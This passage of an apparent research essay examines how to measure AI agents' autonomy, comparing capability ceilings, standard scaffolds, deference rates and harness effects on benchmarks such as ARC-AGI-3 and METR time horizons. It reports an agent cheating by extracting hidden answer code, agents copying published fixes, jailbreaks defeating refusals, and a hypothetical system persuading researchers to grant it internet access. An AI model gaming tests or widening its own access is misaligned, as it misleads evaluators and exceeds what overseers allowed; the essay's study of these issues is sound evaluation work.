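Evaluators would have to try every admissible scaffold to know a model's ceiling, but they can try only a few. Suppose they test scaffolds s₁ to s₃ and the best result is eight hours. C(m), the maximum over all admissible scaffolds, is then at least eight hours and could be nine or forty. Elicitation, the search for better prompts, tools and ways to summarize long conversations, can raise this lower bound, but no finite set of tests can show that nothing better exists.

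Sharkey and colleagues write that tests of behavior can show that something is among a system's absolute capabilities, but "cannot conclusively show that certain behaviors are not." The same limit applies to watching a system in use. Pittman (2024), in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior*, proposes comparing an unfamiliar autonomous vehicle's actions with a list of human actions and converting the result into a level. He treats that level as a minimum because observation cannot establish a maximum. He presents no data for the measure, but this reasoning doesn't depend on its details. For example, someone who has only seen a car keep its lane has no evidence about whether it can merge.

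The lower bound holds for the scaffolds' true performance, but evaluators have only estimates of it. If they try ten equally good scaffolds, one will look best by luck, and reporting its score will overstate the ceiling, whereas incomplete elicitation understates it. Evaluators can correct for the overstatement by running the best-scoring scaffold again on new tasks.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning, or training the model a little further on examples of the task, may give an approximate upper bound on what prompting alone can achieve. This bound is useful, but it does not cover new tools, and because fine-tuning changes the weights, the test strictly measures a different model. They also hope that researchers will learn to read a network's internal workings well enough to show that it lacks some piece of knowledge, for example about dangerous pathogens, but in 2023 they considered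 the available methods inadequate for confident claims of this kind.

A claim that a model lacks a capability rests on an assumption about how hard the evaluators tried to elicit it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists adequate elicitation among the core assumptions behind AI evaluations, and argues that regulation should require developers to state and justify such assumptions. For a rating meant as a ceiling on a model's autonomy, that would mean publishing which scaffolds the evaluators tried and how much effort they spent on each.

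### Reading 3: the result in one standard scaffold

Evaluators can avoid the search by choosing one scaffold and running every model in it:

R(m) = I(m, s₀, p₀, o₀, e₀)

The zeros mark a single reference set-up, the same for all models. Evaluators can measure a model's autonomy in that set-up, and others can check the result. This approach matches one way philosophers have tried to repair the analysis of fragility, by saying that a fragile thing would break if struck under standard conditions. Critics object that nobody can list the standard conditions without ending up with something like "it would break unless it didn't". An evaluation avoids this objection because its reference set-up is a specific version of a piece of software.

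The rating is still arbitrary in that somebody chose s₀, and the choice may suit one model better than another. If a developer trains its model inside its own scaffold and an evaluator tests it in a different one, the result may reflect the mismatch as much as the model. The choice of s₀ also includes how much time the model gets. In a simulation by Goodrich and colleagues, simple agents had to cross a grid with narrow passages to reach a goal. Agents with the same settings succeeded more often with 60 steps than with 40.

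People also tend to forget the reference set-up behind a rating. Without it, a statement such as "this model can work for four hours" sounds like an upper limit, though the model's actual limit may be far higher. It also sounds like a forecast of what a customer will get, but the customer's scaffold may be worse than the evaluator's.

### Two invented models

In this invented example, evaluators run models X and Y in the same three scaffolds, with the same permissions and tasks and no human help. The table gives I in hours.

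| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Scaffold 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scaffold 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Best of the three | 8 | 5 |
| Average | 4⅓ | 4⅓ |

Which model is more autonomous depends on the measure. X has a much higher ceiling, as far as these tests establish it. If scaffold 1 is the standard one, Y can handle tasks twice as long as X. Their averages are the same, since both columns add up to 13.

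The tie depends on two choices. The first is to weight the scaffolds equally. A company that uses scaffolds 1 and 3 half the time each gets an average of 5 hours from X and 4.5 from Y. If it uses scaffold 1 half the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, it gets 3.75 from X and 4.25 from Y. X has the higher average only when three times the weight on scaffold 3 exceeds twice the weight on scaffold 1 plus the weight on scaffold 2.

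The other choice is to average hours. One could argue that going from two hours to four is as large a step as going from four to eight, and so use the geometric mean instead, which gives about 3.6 hours for X and 4.3 for Y.

Philosophers face the same problem with fragility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Manley and Wasserman propose that one thing is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a greater proportion of cases. This requires a way to weight very different cases, and the encyclopedia describes such proportions as extremely difficult to make sense of. Weighting is easier for evaluators, because they can count which scaffolds customers use, but the average rating then describes the market for the model as well as the model.

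Another option is to rank one model above another only if it succeeds wherever the other does and somewhere else besides. Goodrich and colleagues assign levels to robots this way. In a grid simulation, they compared three agents over 50 trials. The first agent reached the goal in every trial that the second did, and in others too, so it had the higher level. The third reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where both of the others failed, so the first agent did not rank above it despite succeeding far more often. Under this kind of rule, X and Y are not comparable, because each beats the other somewhere.

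### Reading 4: a disposition to defer

The readings so far concern how much work a model can do. Someone who calls a model autonomous may mean something else, namely that it tends to press on by itself when it could have consulted a person. To measure this, evaluators hold the permissions fixed and put the model in a set-up where it is able to ask but nothing forces it to. Here I changes its unit. It becomes the share of situations in which the system carries on without handing the decision to anyone, and the rate of deferring is the remainder:

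D(m) = 1 − I(m, s₁, p₁, o₁, e₁)

The subscript 1 marks this new reference set-up, and e₁ is a set of situations in which asking would sometimes be sensible, such as when a billing table may need deleting.

Such a tendency is the closest a bare model comes to autonomy in the sense of self-direction, and it is distinct from capability. Sharkey and colleagues call these tendencies propensities and give the example of GPT-3.5, which usually refuses requests for harmful content. It can still produce that content, as users show when they "jailbreak" it with prompts written to get around its refusals. Similarly, a model could be able to finish an overnight job alone and yet tend to stop at the first doubtful step.

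Propensities are harder to establish than capabilities. One success in any setting shows that a system can do something. To show how it tends to behave, as Sharkey and colleagues note, evaluators need to test it in all possible settings or at least a representative sample, and the space of settings is very large. Settings also differ in the wording of the prompt. An instruction to "check with me before deleting anything" will probably raise D, so evaluators have to keep the instructions fixed, and the result then describes the model under those instructions.

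Models also stop for different reasons. A weak model may hand the job back because it is stuck, while a strong one may do so because it has noticed a risk, and both kinds of stop raise D. Evaluators could separate the two by using only tasks that the model can finish alone, but they would need its capability results first, and models of different strength would be tested on different tasks.

The rate also doesn't show whether the model asks at the right moments. Suppose two models each run the billing repair 20 times, and the backup is stale in 10 of those runs. One model asks before deleting in 9 of the 10 runs with a stale backup and in 1 of the 10 with a fresh one. The other asks in 5 of each. Both defer in half of their runs, so D is 0.5 for both, but the first is a much better safeguard because it asks mostly when the backup is stale.

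*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* describes a personal assistant that has more options than asking its user or carrying on. The assistant picks up a critical warning from the user's workplace, a burst of family messages about a school event and an alert that the user has not moved for hours. It could raise any of these at once, wait, keep watching or stay silent. An assistant that interrupts three times involves its user a great deal but still judges badly. The paper therefore proposes a way to assess whole episodes of behavior, from what the system notices to what it decides to do or leave alone, but does not test it.

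Evaluators should report how often a model hands back decisions and, separately, how often it does things the request did not cover. A model that never asks may still stay within its instructions, while one that asks often may tidy up unmentioned files between questions. A single figure for "deference" would hide this difference.

### Reading 5: a function from deployments to levels

The last reading keeps the model fixed and leaves the other places open:

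F(s, p, o, e) = I(m, s, p, o, e), for one model m

F is a function that gives one result for each deployment. A company can turn the results into levels by dividing them into bands, but the model itself has no single level, only the whole function. Fragility may be similar. Many philosophers think that one disposition can show itself in several ways, so a fragile thing would respond to twisting and shaking as well as to blows.

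The ceiling and the standard-scaffold result are both values of this function, so they can differ on X and Y and both be correct. The rate of deferring comes from the same five places but uses a different count.

Nobody could measure the function in full. Three scaffolds, four sets of permissions, four oversight arrangements and five environments already make 240 combinations, and running 100 tasks in each would take 24,000 runs. Evaluators would have to test some combinations and estimate the rest. Those estimates may be poor where the factors interact, for example when a new approval rule changes the prompt.

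The inputs may also change during a run. Sharkey and colleagues use the concept of reachable capabilities because a system can sometimes widen its own affordances. They imagine a dangerous system that can contact the outside only through a terminal, which it uses to persuade researchers to give it internet access. The p at the end of the run then differs from the p that the evaluators recorded at the start. The password left on the test machine in set-up C is a less dramatic example. Pittman similarly observes that autonomous systems in general may operate above or below the level their designers stated.

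The main objection to reading 5 is that if dependence on circumstances ruled out a single number, hardly anything could have one. A car's fuel consumption depends on the road, the load and the driver, yet a standard test still gives buyers a useful figure.

The objection is right that dependence on the scaffold does not by itself rule out a useful rating of the bare model. A standard fuel consumption figure for cars is useful because a car that burns less fuel than another in the test will usually burn less on the road too. Similarly, if one scaffold added two hours to every model's result and another added five, the models would keep the same order with either, and one number per model would be enough to rank them. The figures for X and Y were chosen to break this pattern. Moving from scaffold 1 to scaffold 3 adds six hours for X and one for Y, which reverses their order.

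Whether a single rating of a bare model is defensible therefore depends on how often changing the scaffold changes the ranking of real models. Finding out takes experiments that run several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks, because the answer can't be worked out from the definitions.

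## How much the scaffold changes what a model does unaided

In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in one scaffold and 99.9% in another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the test and wrote the report, calls these scaffolds harnesses. The test consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a player takes with a human baseline, so it is not simply the share of games solved.

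### One model in two harnesses

Before each move, a model such as Astra produces reasoning that users don't see. ARC Prize's Standard harness does not carry this reasoning forward, so the model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses the history when the conversation grows long. Neither harness includes advice on how to play.

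ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six settings for how much reasoning the model does.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and it cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000. Reasoning effort seems to matter a great deal for this model in the Standard results but hardly at all in the Provider Adapter results, partly because scores near 100% have little room to differ.

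ARC Prize compares models by their Standard results because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, which supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The Provider Adapter result measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Competitors' models do not have OpenAI's features, so the 99.9% score can't be compared with their Standard scores. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

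OpenAI had already criticized the test conditions in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With reasoning kept and compaction turned on, Sol scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra later showed a gain too. OpenAI also has a point that a neutral interface can affect models unequally, because it favors models that write good notes over models trained to rely on retained reasoning.

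Press reports soon made the mistake of comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, a caveat missing from TNW's own launch coverage, which had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. The remaining 37 points came from changing the harness. This split depends on the order of the two changes. If Sol had been moved to the better harness first, part of the harness's contribution would have appeared before the switch to Astra, and the newer model would account for a different share of the gain.

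A rating of the bare model can use 62.7% as Astra's result in one standard scaffold, or 99.9% as a better lower bound on its capability ceiling for these games. Both figures are correct, but neither measures how well Astra repairs a billing export.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of how much work a model can do unaided is the time horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it paid skilled professionals to do the task and took the geometric mean of their completion times, counting only successful attempts. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve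 that predicts success from task length.

If h is the 50% horizon, t is the human time for a task, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve has this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The predicted success rate is one half when the task length t equals the 50% horizon h. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^β equals one quarter. A hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of four hours therefore has an 80% horizon of one hour if β is 1, but only 15 minutes if β is 0.5. A horizon quoted without its success rate leaves out much of the information. METR does not report a 99% horizon, partly because it would need many more tasks, all of them very short.

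METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a four-hour horizon may work alone for much less than four hours. Its 50% success rate on four-hour tasks is an average across those tasks, not its chance of completing each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

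METR picks a scaffold for each model by trying it on a small development set of tasks. Most of its measurements use either ReAct or Triframe. ReAct is a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and acts again. Before each action, Triframe makes one extra call to the model to suggest a strategy, several more to propose actions, and others to rate the proposals. It then runs only the best-rated action.

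The scoring can matter more than the scaffold. In June, METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its ReAct scaffold and detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested there. By cheating METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR obtained three results from the same data:

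| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The model, scaffold and tasks were the same in all three rows, but the highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and it regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. It also believes that the scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post, though METR says this changed no conclusions.

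How to score runs in which the model steals the answer depends on the purpose of the evaluation. An evaluator measuring the most a model can do honestly should fail them, because they are no evidence that the model can do the task. A company planning an unattended overnight run should care about the stealing itself, since it shows what the system may do with its access.

METR's tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, as METR acknowledges, and software can score them automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update on its internal use of agents, estimates that in October 2026 agents succeeded on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded in 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. This puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time well below even the lowest of METR's three figures for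 Sol. However, the two sets of tasks differ, and so do the people whose time is used to measure task length, since METR's contractors start each task with little context.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, in its November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

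### Commercial coding products against simple loops

The essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the recent progress in practice came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR misses this progress because it tests every model in "Inspect", a harness that is "almost certainly worse". Inspect is actually the framework in which METR runs its evaluations, and the scaffold inside it can vary. In a reply under the essay, someone from METR said that METR had tested both Claude Code and Codex.

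METR (2026) published the comparison in February. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. It tested whether the differences could be due to chance with a bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the results and recomputes the horizons each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what one would expect from two equally good scaffolds. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which somewhat favors METR's own scaffold but is not statistically significant. Earlier tests with other models had also shown no major improvement from the commercial products.

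METR checked whether its test was unfair. It read transcripts where a product did much worse than the simple scaffold, and rescored some runs that had failed for technical reasons. It also raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the horizon. It acknowledged that its set-up of both products was rough and that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex, might do better in that product.

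This null result comes from a small number of models, and the intervals around their time horizons are wide, so it can't rule out a moderate advantage for either side. It is still evidence against the critic's confident claim.

Other comparisons seem to show a larger effect from the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness (2026)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, in a standardized scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites differences of up to nearly 48 percentage points in a single model's scores on another leaderboard.

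Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, explain why such figures are hard to interpret. Most come from one run in each scaffold, yet in an earlier study, scores from ten runs of the same set-up differed by up to 6 points. Sometimes the scaffolds also differ in how well they are connected to the test. In one comparison they cite, the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

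Their own experiment therefore compares each change of harness with a rerun of the same harness. They ran seven models in Claude Code, its open competitor OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software repairs, changing the harness altered the result of 13% of the tasks at the median, and rerunning the same harness also altered 13%. Four of the models ran in all three harnesses on a larger set of 447 tasks. Averaged over those four, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2.

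Some pairings of model and harness did differ. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, and the deficit coincided with responses that hit an output limit, which OpenCode does not continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. A buyer who generalized from either result would misjudge the other model. The harness also changed the cost, by less than 10% for some models and by a factor of three to four for another.

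Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested the assumption that a developer's own harness suits its models best. Claude Opus 4.8 ran on 80 private tasks in Anthropic's harness and in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 did the same with OpenAI's harness. Compared with the neutral harness, Opus scored 1.25 points lower in its developer's harness and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher, but both intervals include zero. The Opus average combines opposite results: in Anthropic's harness, it scored 9 points lower on 61 repository tasks and 23.7 points higher on 19 contest problems. Arjmandi found this split after seeing the data and asks for a replication designed to test it. The 80 tasks also over-represent those on which the two developers' products had differed in an earlier round, so the averages don't describe ordinary coding work.

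### Large differences under controlled conditions

The null results concern capable coding models with ample context. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Sydney Lewis, 2026) reports a much larger effect when the model was restricted to a context window of 20,480 tokens, which a long coding session soon fills. One version of the harness sent the whole conversation. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and reacted when the work stalled or repeated itself. The model completely solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. The same changes also helped three other models without retuning.

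*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) registered its hypotheses in advance and tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. One scaffold was ReAct, another made the model write a plan before it received any tools, and the third split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. The gap between the best and worst scaffold reached 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions.

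That figure excludes attempts affected by a software fault. If those are counted as wrong answers, the gap is 14 points. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may explain some of the difference. The result still contradicts Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable gained the most from structure on the harder questions.

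Small tests can easily exaggerate a scaffold's effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks (2026)* reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks differed by 0.267, or 4 tasks, between two scaffolds. When the evaluators ran another model twice in the same set-up, its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of 2 tasks out of 15.

The largest reliable gains seem to come from removing obstacles, such as a window that is too small or software that discards the model's reasoning. If a scaffold already handles these well, a more elaborate one helps less, at least on coding tasks. Starace's results are a reason not to assume this holds for every kind of work.

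### Does the scaffold reorder the models?

A single rating of a bare model can be useful if models rank in the same order across scaffolds. Liu and Han's larger set of tasks allows a direct test of this for four models. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model passed in each scaffold, averaged where a pairing ran twice and rounded to whole numbers.

| Harness | Claude Opus 5.5 (391 tasks) | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
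|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 95 | 83 | 78 | 70 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 93 | 82 | 79 | 71 |
| OpenCode | 93 | 84 | 70 | 67 |

The models rank in the same order in every row. On the 45 hardest tasks, Opus 5.5 was also first and Qwen3.6 last in every harness, but models in the middle changed places. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was second in OpenCode and fourth in mini-SWE-agent. Starace cites a larger study by Ndzomga, with 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which absolute scores became harder to predict when the scaffold changed, while the rank order stayed stable. A rating in one standard scaffold can therefore separate models that are far apart, but it is much less reliable for close competitors.

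Researchers also try to say what share of the differences in score belongs to the model and what share to the scaffold. *MedicalHarness (2026)* sets out a method that splits the variation into four parts: the model, the harness, their interaction, and the differences between repeated runs. The harness share is

(SS_H + SS_MH) / SS_T

SS is a sum of squared differences from the average. SS_H is the part due to the harness alone, SS_MH is the part due to some harnesses suiting some models better than others, and SS_T is the total.

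The invented models X and Y have the same average over their three scaffolds, so the model accounts for none of the variation. The scaffold alone accounts for about 67% and the interaction between model and scaffold for the other 33%, which makes the harness share 100%. Yet X reaches 8 hours in its best scaffold and Y only 5. The harness share describes variation within a particular set of models and scaffolds, and doesn't measure how high any one model can go.

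*SWE-Bench Pro V2 (2026)* ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7% and the choice of scaffold 0.3%. The model's share would presumably have been larger if the test had included a very weak model. Although the scaffold explained little of the variation overall, one model, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one scaffold than in the other two. Another, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

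Public leaderboards are a poor source for such calculations. *Agent Evaluation Reliability (2026)* finds that most scaffolds appear in only one benchmark, so it is hard to tell an easy benchmark from a good scaffold. It also concludes that rankings of bare models are less reliable than they look when people credit the model with everything it achieved in a scaffold.

### Extending reach and supplying the plan

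Scaffolds extend what a model can see, remember and act on, and they can also supply part of the plan. These two kinds of help matter differently for autonomy. The Provider Adapter gives the first kind by letting Astra keep its earlier reasoning, and Astra still has to work out every game itself. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game, Astra wrote its own programs to find routes and predict the guards' movements. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human players had no such tools.

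*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of supplying part of a plan. Coding agents had to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 for a model that handles images and text. A fixed program trained the model on each selection, tested it on eight benchmarks and returned the scores. The agent could then revise its selection, for ten rounds in all. Random selection scored 31.9 on average, and training on the whole pool scored 37.1.

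Kang and colleagues then kept Claude Code and Opus 4.7 fixed and changed only the instructions. Two "light" versions offered optional advice, and two "heavy" ones imposed a procedure.

| Instructions | Average score | Range | Rounds that tried a new kind of method | Rounds that cited concrete evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.7 | 32.5–34.0 | 27% | 57% |
| Light: list of possible strategies | 33.8 | 33.7–34.0 | 43% | 51% |
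| Light: research papers to consult | 33.6 | 33.4–33.7 | 38% | 70% |
| Heavy: observation and hypothesis before each change | 32.9 | 32.5–33.3 | 34% | 91% |
| Heavy: adapt a published method each time | 34.0 | 32.6–34.9 | 67% | 100% |

The agent produced valid, working selections even with the plain instructions. The light versions of the scaffold mostly changed its plans. It named more sophisticated methods but usually carried out a simple variant, such as changing the proportions of data from each source. It regularly implemented new kinds of method only when the instructions required it to adapt a published one. The best result, 34.9, came from selecting the examples on which the model made large errors and then removing those with the largest errors, which were probably noise.

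The gain in score is less certain than the change in behavior. The average score rose by 0.3 points, but scores in sessions with that procedure had a standard deviation of 0.8. The other heavy procedure made the agent justify nearly everything and lowered its score. Kang and colleagues note that each heavy version combines several ingredients, so they can't tell which one matters. Opus 4.7, the model inside the agent, also assigned the labels in the last two columns.

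The agent with the best procedure got further without help during the run because people had already told it how to proceed. In the billing case, an engineer could write a scaffold that makes the system read the error log, compare the date formats and then patch the converter. More models would finish the repair overnight, and a time horizon measured with this scaffold would rise. But the engineer would have made the diagnosis, so the run would show less independence than one in which the model found the fault itself. A count of interventions during the run would miss the engineer's help because it came before the run started.

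Every agent gets instructions, and an employee who follows a manual still works alone, so the difference between instructing an agent and doing part of its work is one of degree. One way to judge it is to ask whether the same instructions would work for the next job without being rewritten. The procedure of adapting a published method would work for other data-selection jobs, because it leaves the agent to choose the method and the problem it should solve. The engineer's steps for the billing export would not, because they fit only one fault. In Starace's planning scaffolds, the model writes the plan itself, so the scaffold sets the order of work without supplying a solution.

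A scaffold that gives a model web access can also let it find a published solution. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access and fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network. Copying a published fix may be the best thing to do for a company with a broken export, but it is little evidence that the model could have repaired the fault itself.

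### Work with a person at hand

Nearly all of these experiments ran without human involvement. Arjmandi switched off the approval steps in the developers' harnesses, and METR's agents work without human input. The results therefore apply much more to set-up C, the unattended run on a test machine, than to set-up B, where an employee accepts each edit.

One reason METR gives for Claude Code and Codex doing no better than its own scaffolds is that people mostly use the products interactively and check in on the work. In many of METR's runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended with a short report to a user who wasn't there, offering, for example, to commit its changes. That report is wasted effort in an automatic test, but it gives an employee working with Codex a sensible moment to look at the changes.

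A success rate also leaves out details that matter more when someone is watching the run. Arjmandi limited each run to 20 minutes, and 22 of the 81 runs that reached the limit had already produced a correct repair. An employee watching one of these runs could have taken the repair and stopped the run, but an unattended system would have kept going.

Changing a model's harness can change how it fails without changing how often. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared each model family's own harness with a neutral one on 570 cases. In one group of cases, when the model GLM was moved from its own harness to the neutral one, its rate of failure from acting too early fell from 0.66 to 0.29, its rate of failure to act at all rose from 0.01 to 0.37, and its overall failure rate hardly changed. The kind of failure matters because an employee can prompt a system that has done nothing, but may be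 too late to stop one that has already acted.

Some tests include a user, such as the customer-service tasks, in which another language model plays the customer. The evaluators kept that model the same throughout. The simulated customer makes requests and answers questions, but it does not review edits or notice risky commands. To learn how a scaffold affects supervised work, researchers would have to run the same model with real reviewers and different approval rules, and record both the reviewers' time and the number of finished tasks.

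Until someone does this, a company should be careful about using the null results to choose a product. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied on average in Liu and Han's comparison, which is a good reason to consider cost when choosing software for overnight runs on isolated copies. It is a much weaker reason to give mini-SWE-agent, the simpler harness, to an employee who must approve every change, because that employee may have to judge raw shell commands where Claude Code would show an edit to a file.

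## What a level is attached to: product, configuration or session

Users can switch Claude Code between approval modes, so an autonomy level for "Claude Code" could describe the product as Anthropic ships it, one configuration, or a single session. Carmakers faced this problem earlier, because one car can offer both cruise control and a feature that parks it with nobody inside.

### The rule for cars

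SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016, defines six levels. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature with both, while the person supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under set conditions but may prompt the person to take over. A Level 4 system is also limited to set conditions, but it deals with failures by itself, for instance by pulling over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a typically skilled person could.

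SAE International's driving automation levels apply to whichever feature is running. One car might offer cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4, and its owner can also drive it at Level 0 with everything switched off. SAE therefore advises against calling a vehicle automated or autonomous. It recommends different phrases for a vehicle that has a Level 4 system and a vehicle that such a system is currently driving.

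A full description of a driving feature gives both its level and its operational design domain, the conditions in which the manufacturer intends it to work, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. Airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades because they follow enclosed courses where little can go wrong, while a Level 3 feature that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather needs much better technology. SAE International uses the level numbers as names for different divisions of work between person and system, so it doesn't rank Level 4 as "better" than Level 3 or allow fractions such as 2.5.

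The April 2021 edition is still current. ISO's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) is the technically equivalent international edition. DIN, the German standards body, lists a successor in preparation since August 2023.

### What the rule settles and what it leaves open

Under SAE International's standard, a level applies to a particular driving feature rather than to the whole car, so anyone stating a level must say which feature they mean. The manufacturer assigns the level according to its design intention, because SAE holds that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes the level and the domain together as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do.

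A level of this kind describes the person's intended role, not how much independence the company gives the system on a given day. If a company tests a Level 4 feature on public roads with a supervising driver at the wheel, the feature remains at Level 4. The test car then has the same level as a driverless taxi, although only the test car has somebody watching the road. The same reasoning would give the agent in the billing case its top level in set-up B, provided that its developer intended it for unattended work and the company had added the approval step for a trial period.

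The rule also leaves open what counts as one feature. Tellis's *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables* presents a different approach from a group of six carmakers, who apply a level to the set of all functions a driver can engage at once, whichever system provides them, and so don't need to define "feature". If one system steers, another controls speed, and the driver can use both at once, the level applies to the combination.

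The carmakers' version suits agents better. Suppose the code editor in set-up B needs the employee's approval before each file edit, but someone has also connected an outside database tool that never needs approval. Rated separately, the editor is closely supervised and the database tool is a minor accessory. Together they let the system change live customer records while the employee is approving file edits.

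### Where agents differ from cars

Driving automation has a fixed task, which SAE International divides into steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning maneuvers, and signaling to others. The list excludes choosing the destination and scheduling the trip. An engineer can therefore note whether the person or the system performs each part. An agent's job changes with each request, and nobody has drawn up a similar list for "fix the billing export". It isn't clear whether deciding which fault to fix first is part of that job or, like choosing a destination, outside it.

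Each of a car's features also has stable limits, because the manufacturer sets exactly one operational design domain for it. But an agent's customer can add a tool, paste in a password or connect another company's service after the developer has finished its work. No manufacturer has taken responsibility for the resulting combination, so there may be no design intention to consult.

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is who brings the car to a safe stop when something goes wrong, which usually means parking it with the hazard lights on. An agent that has deleted a company's billing table and not yet rebuilt it has no comparable safe stop. Stopping leaves the company without the table, and continuing may load a stale backup. A developer has to define a safe stopping point for each kind of job before it can promise that an agent will handle its own failures.

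### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define their five levels only by the user's role, so they don't need a fixed task. For each level, they list controls that an agent must offer.

| Level | What the user does | Controls the agent must offer | Billing set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for particular subtasks | An explicit request or approval before each action | A, and B in part |
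| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit or take over any of it | Handover in both directions and a shared view of progress | B in part |
| 3. Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but may have no way to take over | Ways to collect detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | None |
| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | Approval requests, with conditions that the user can set | None as described |
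| 5. Observer | Reads the activity logs | An emergency off-switch | C and D |

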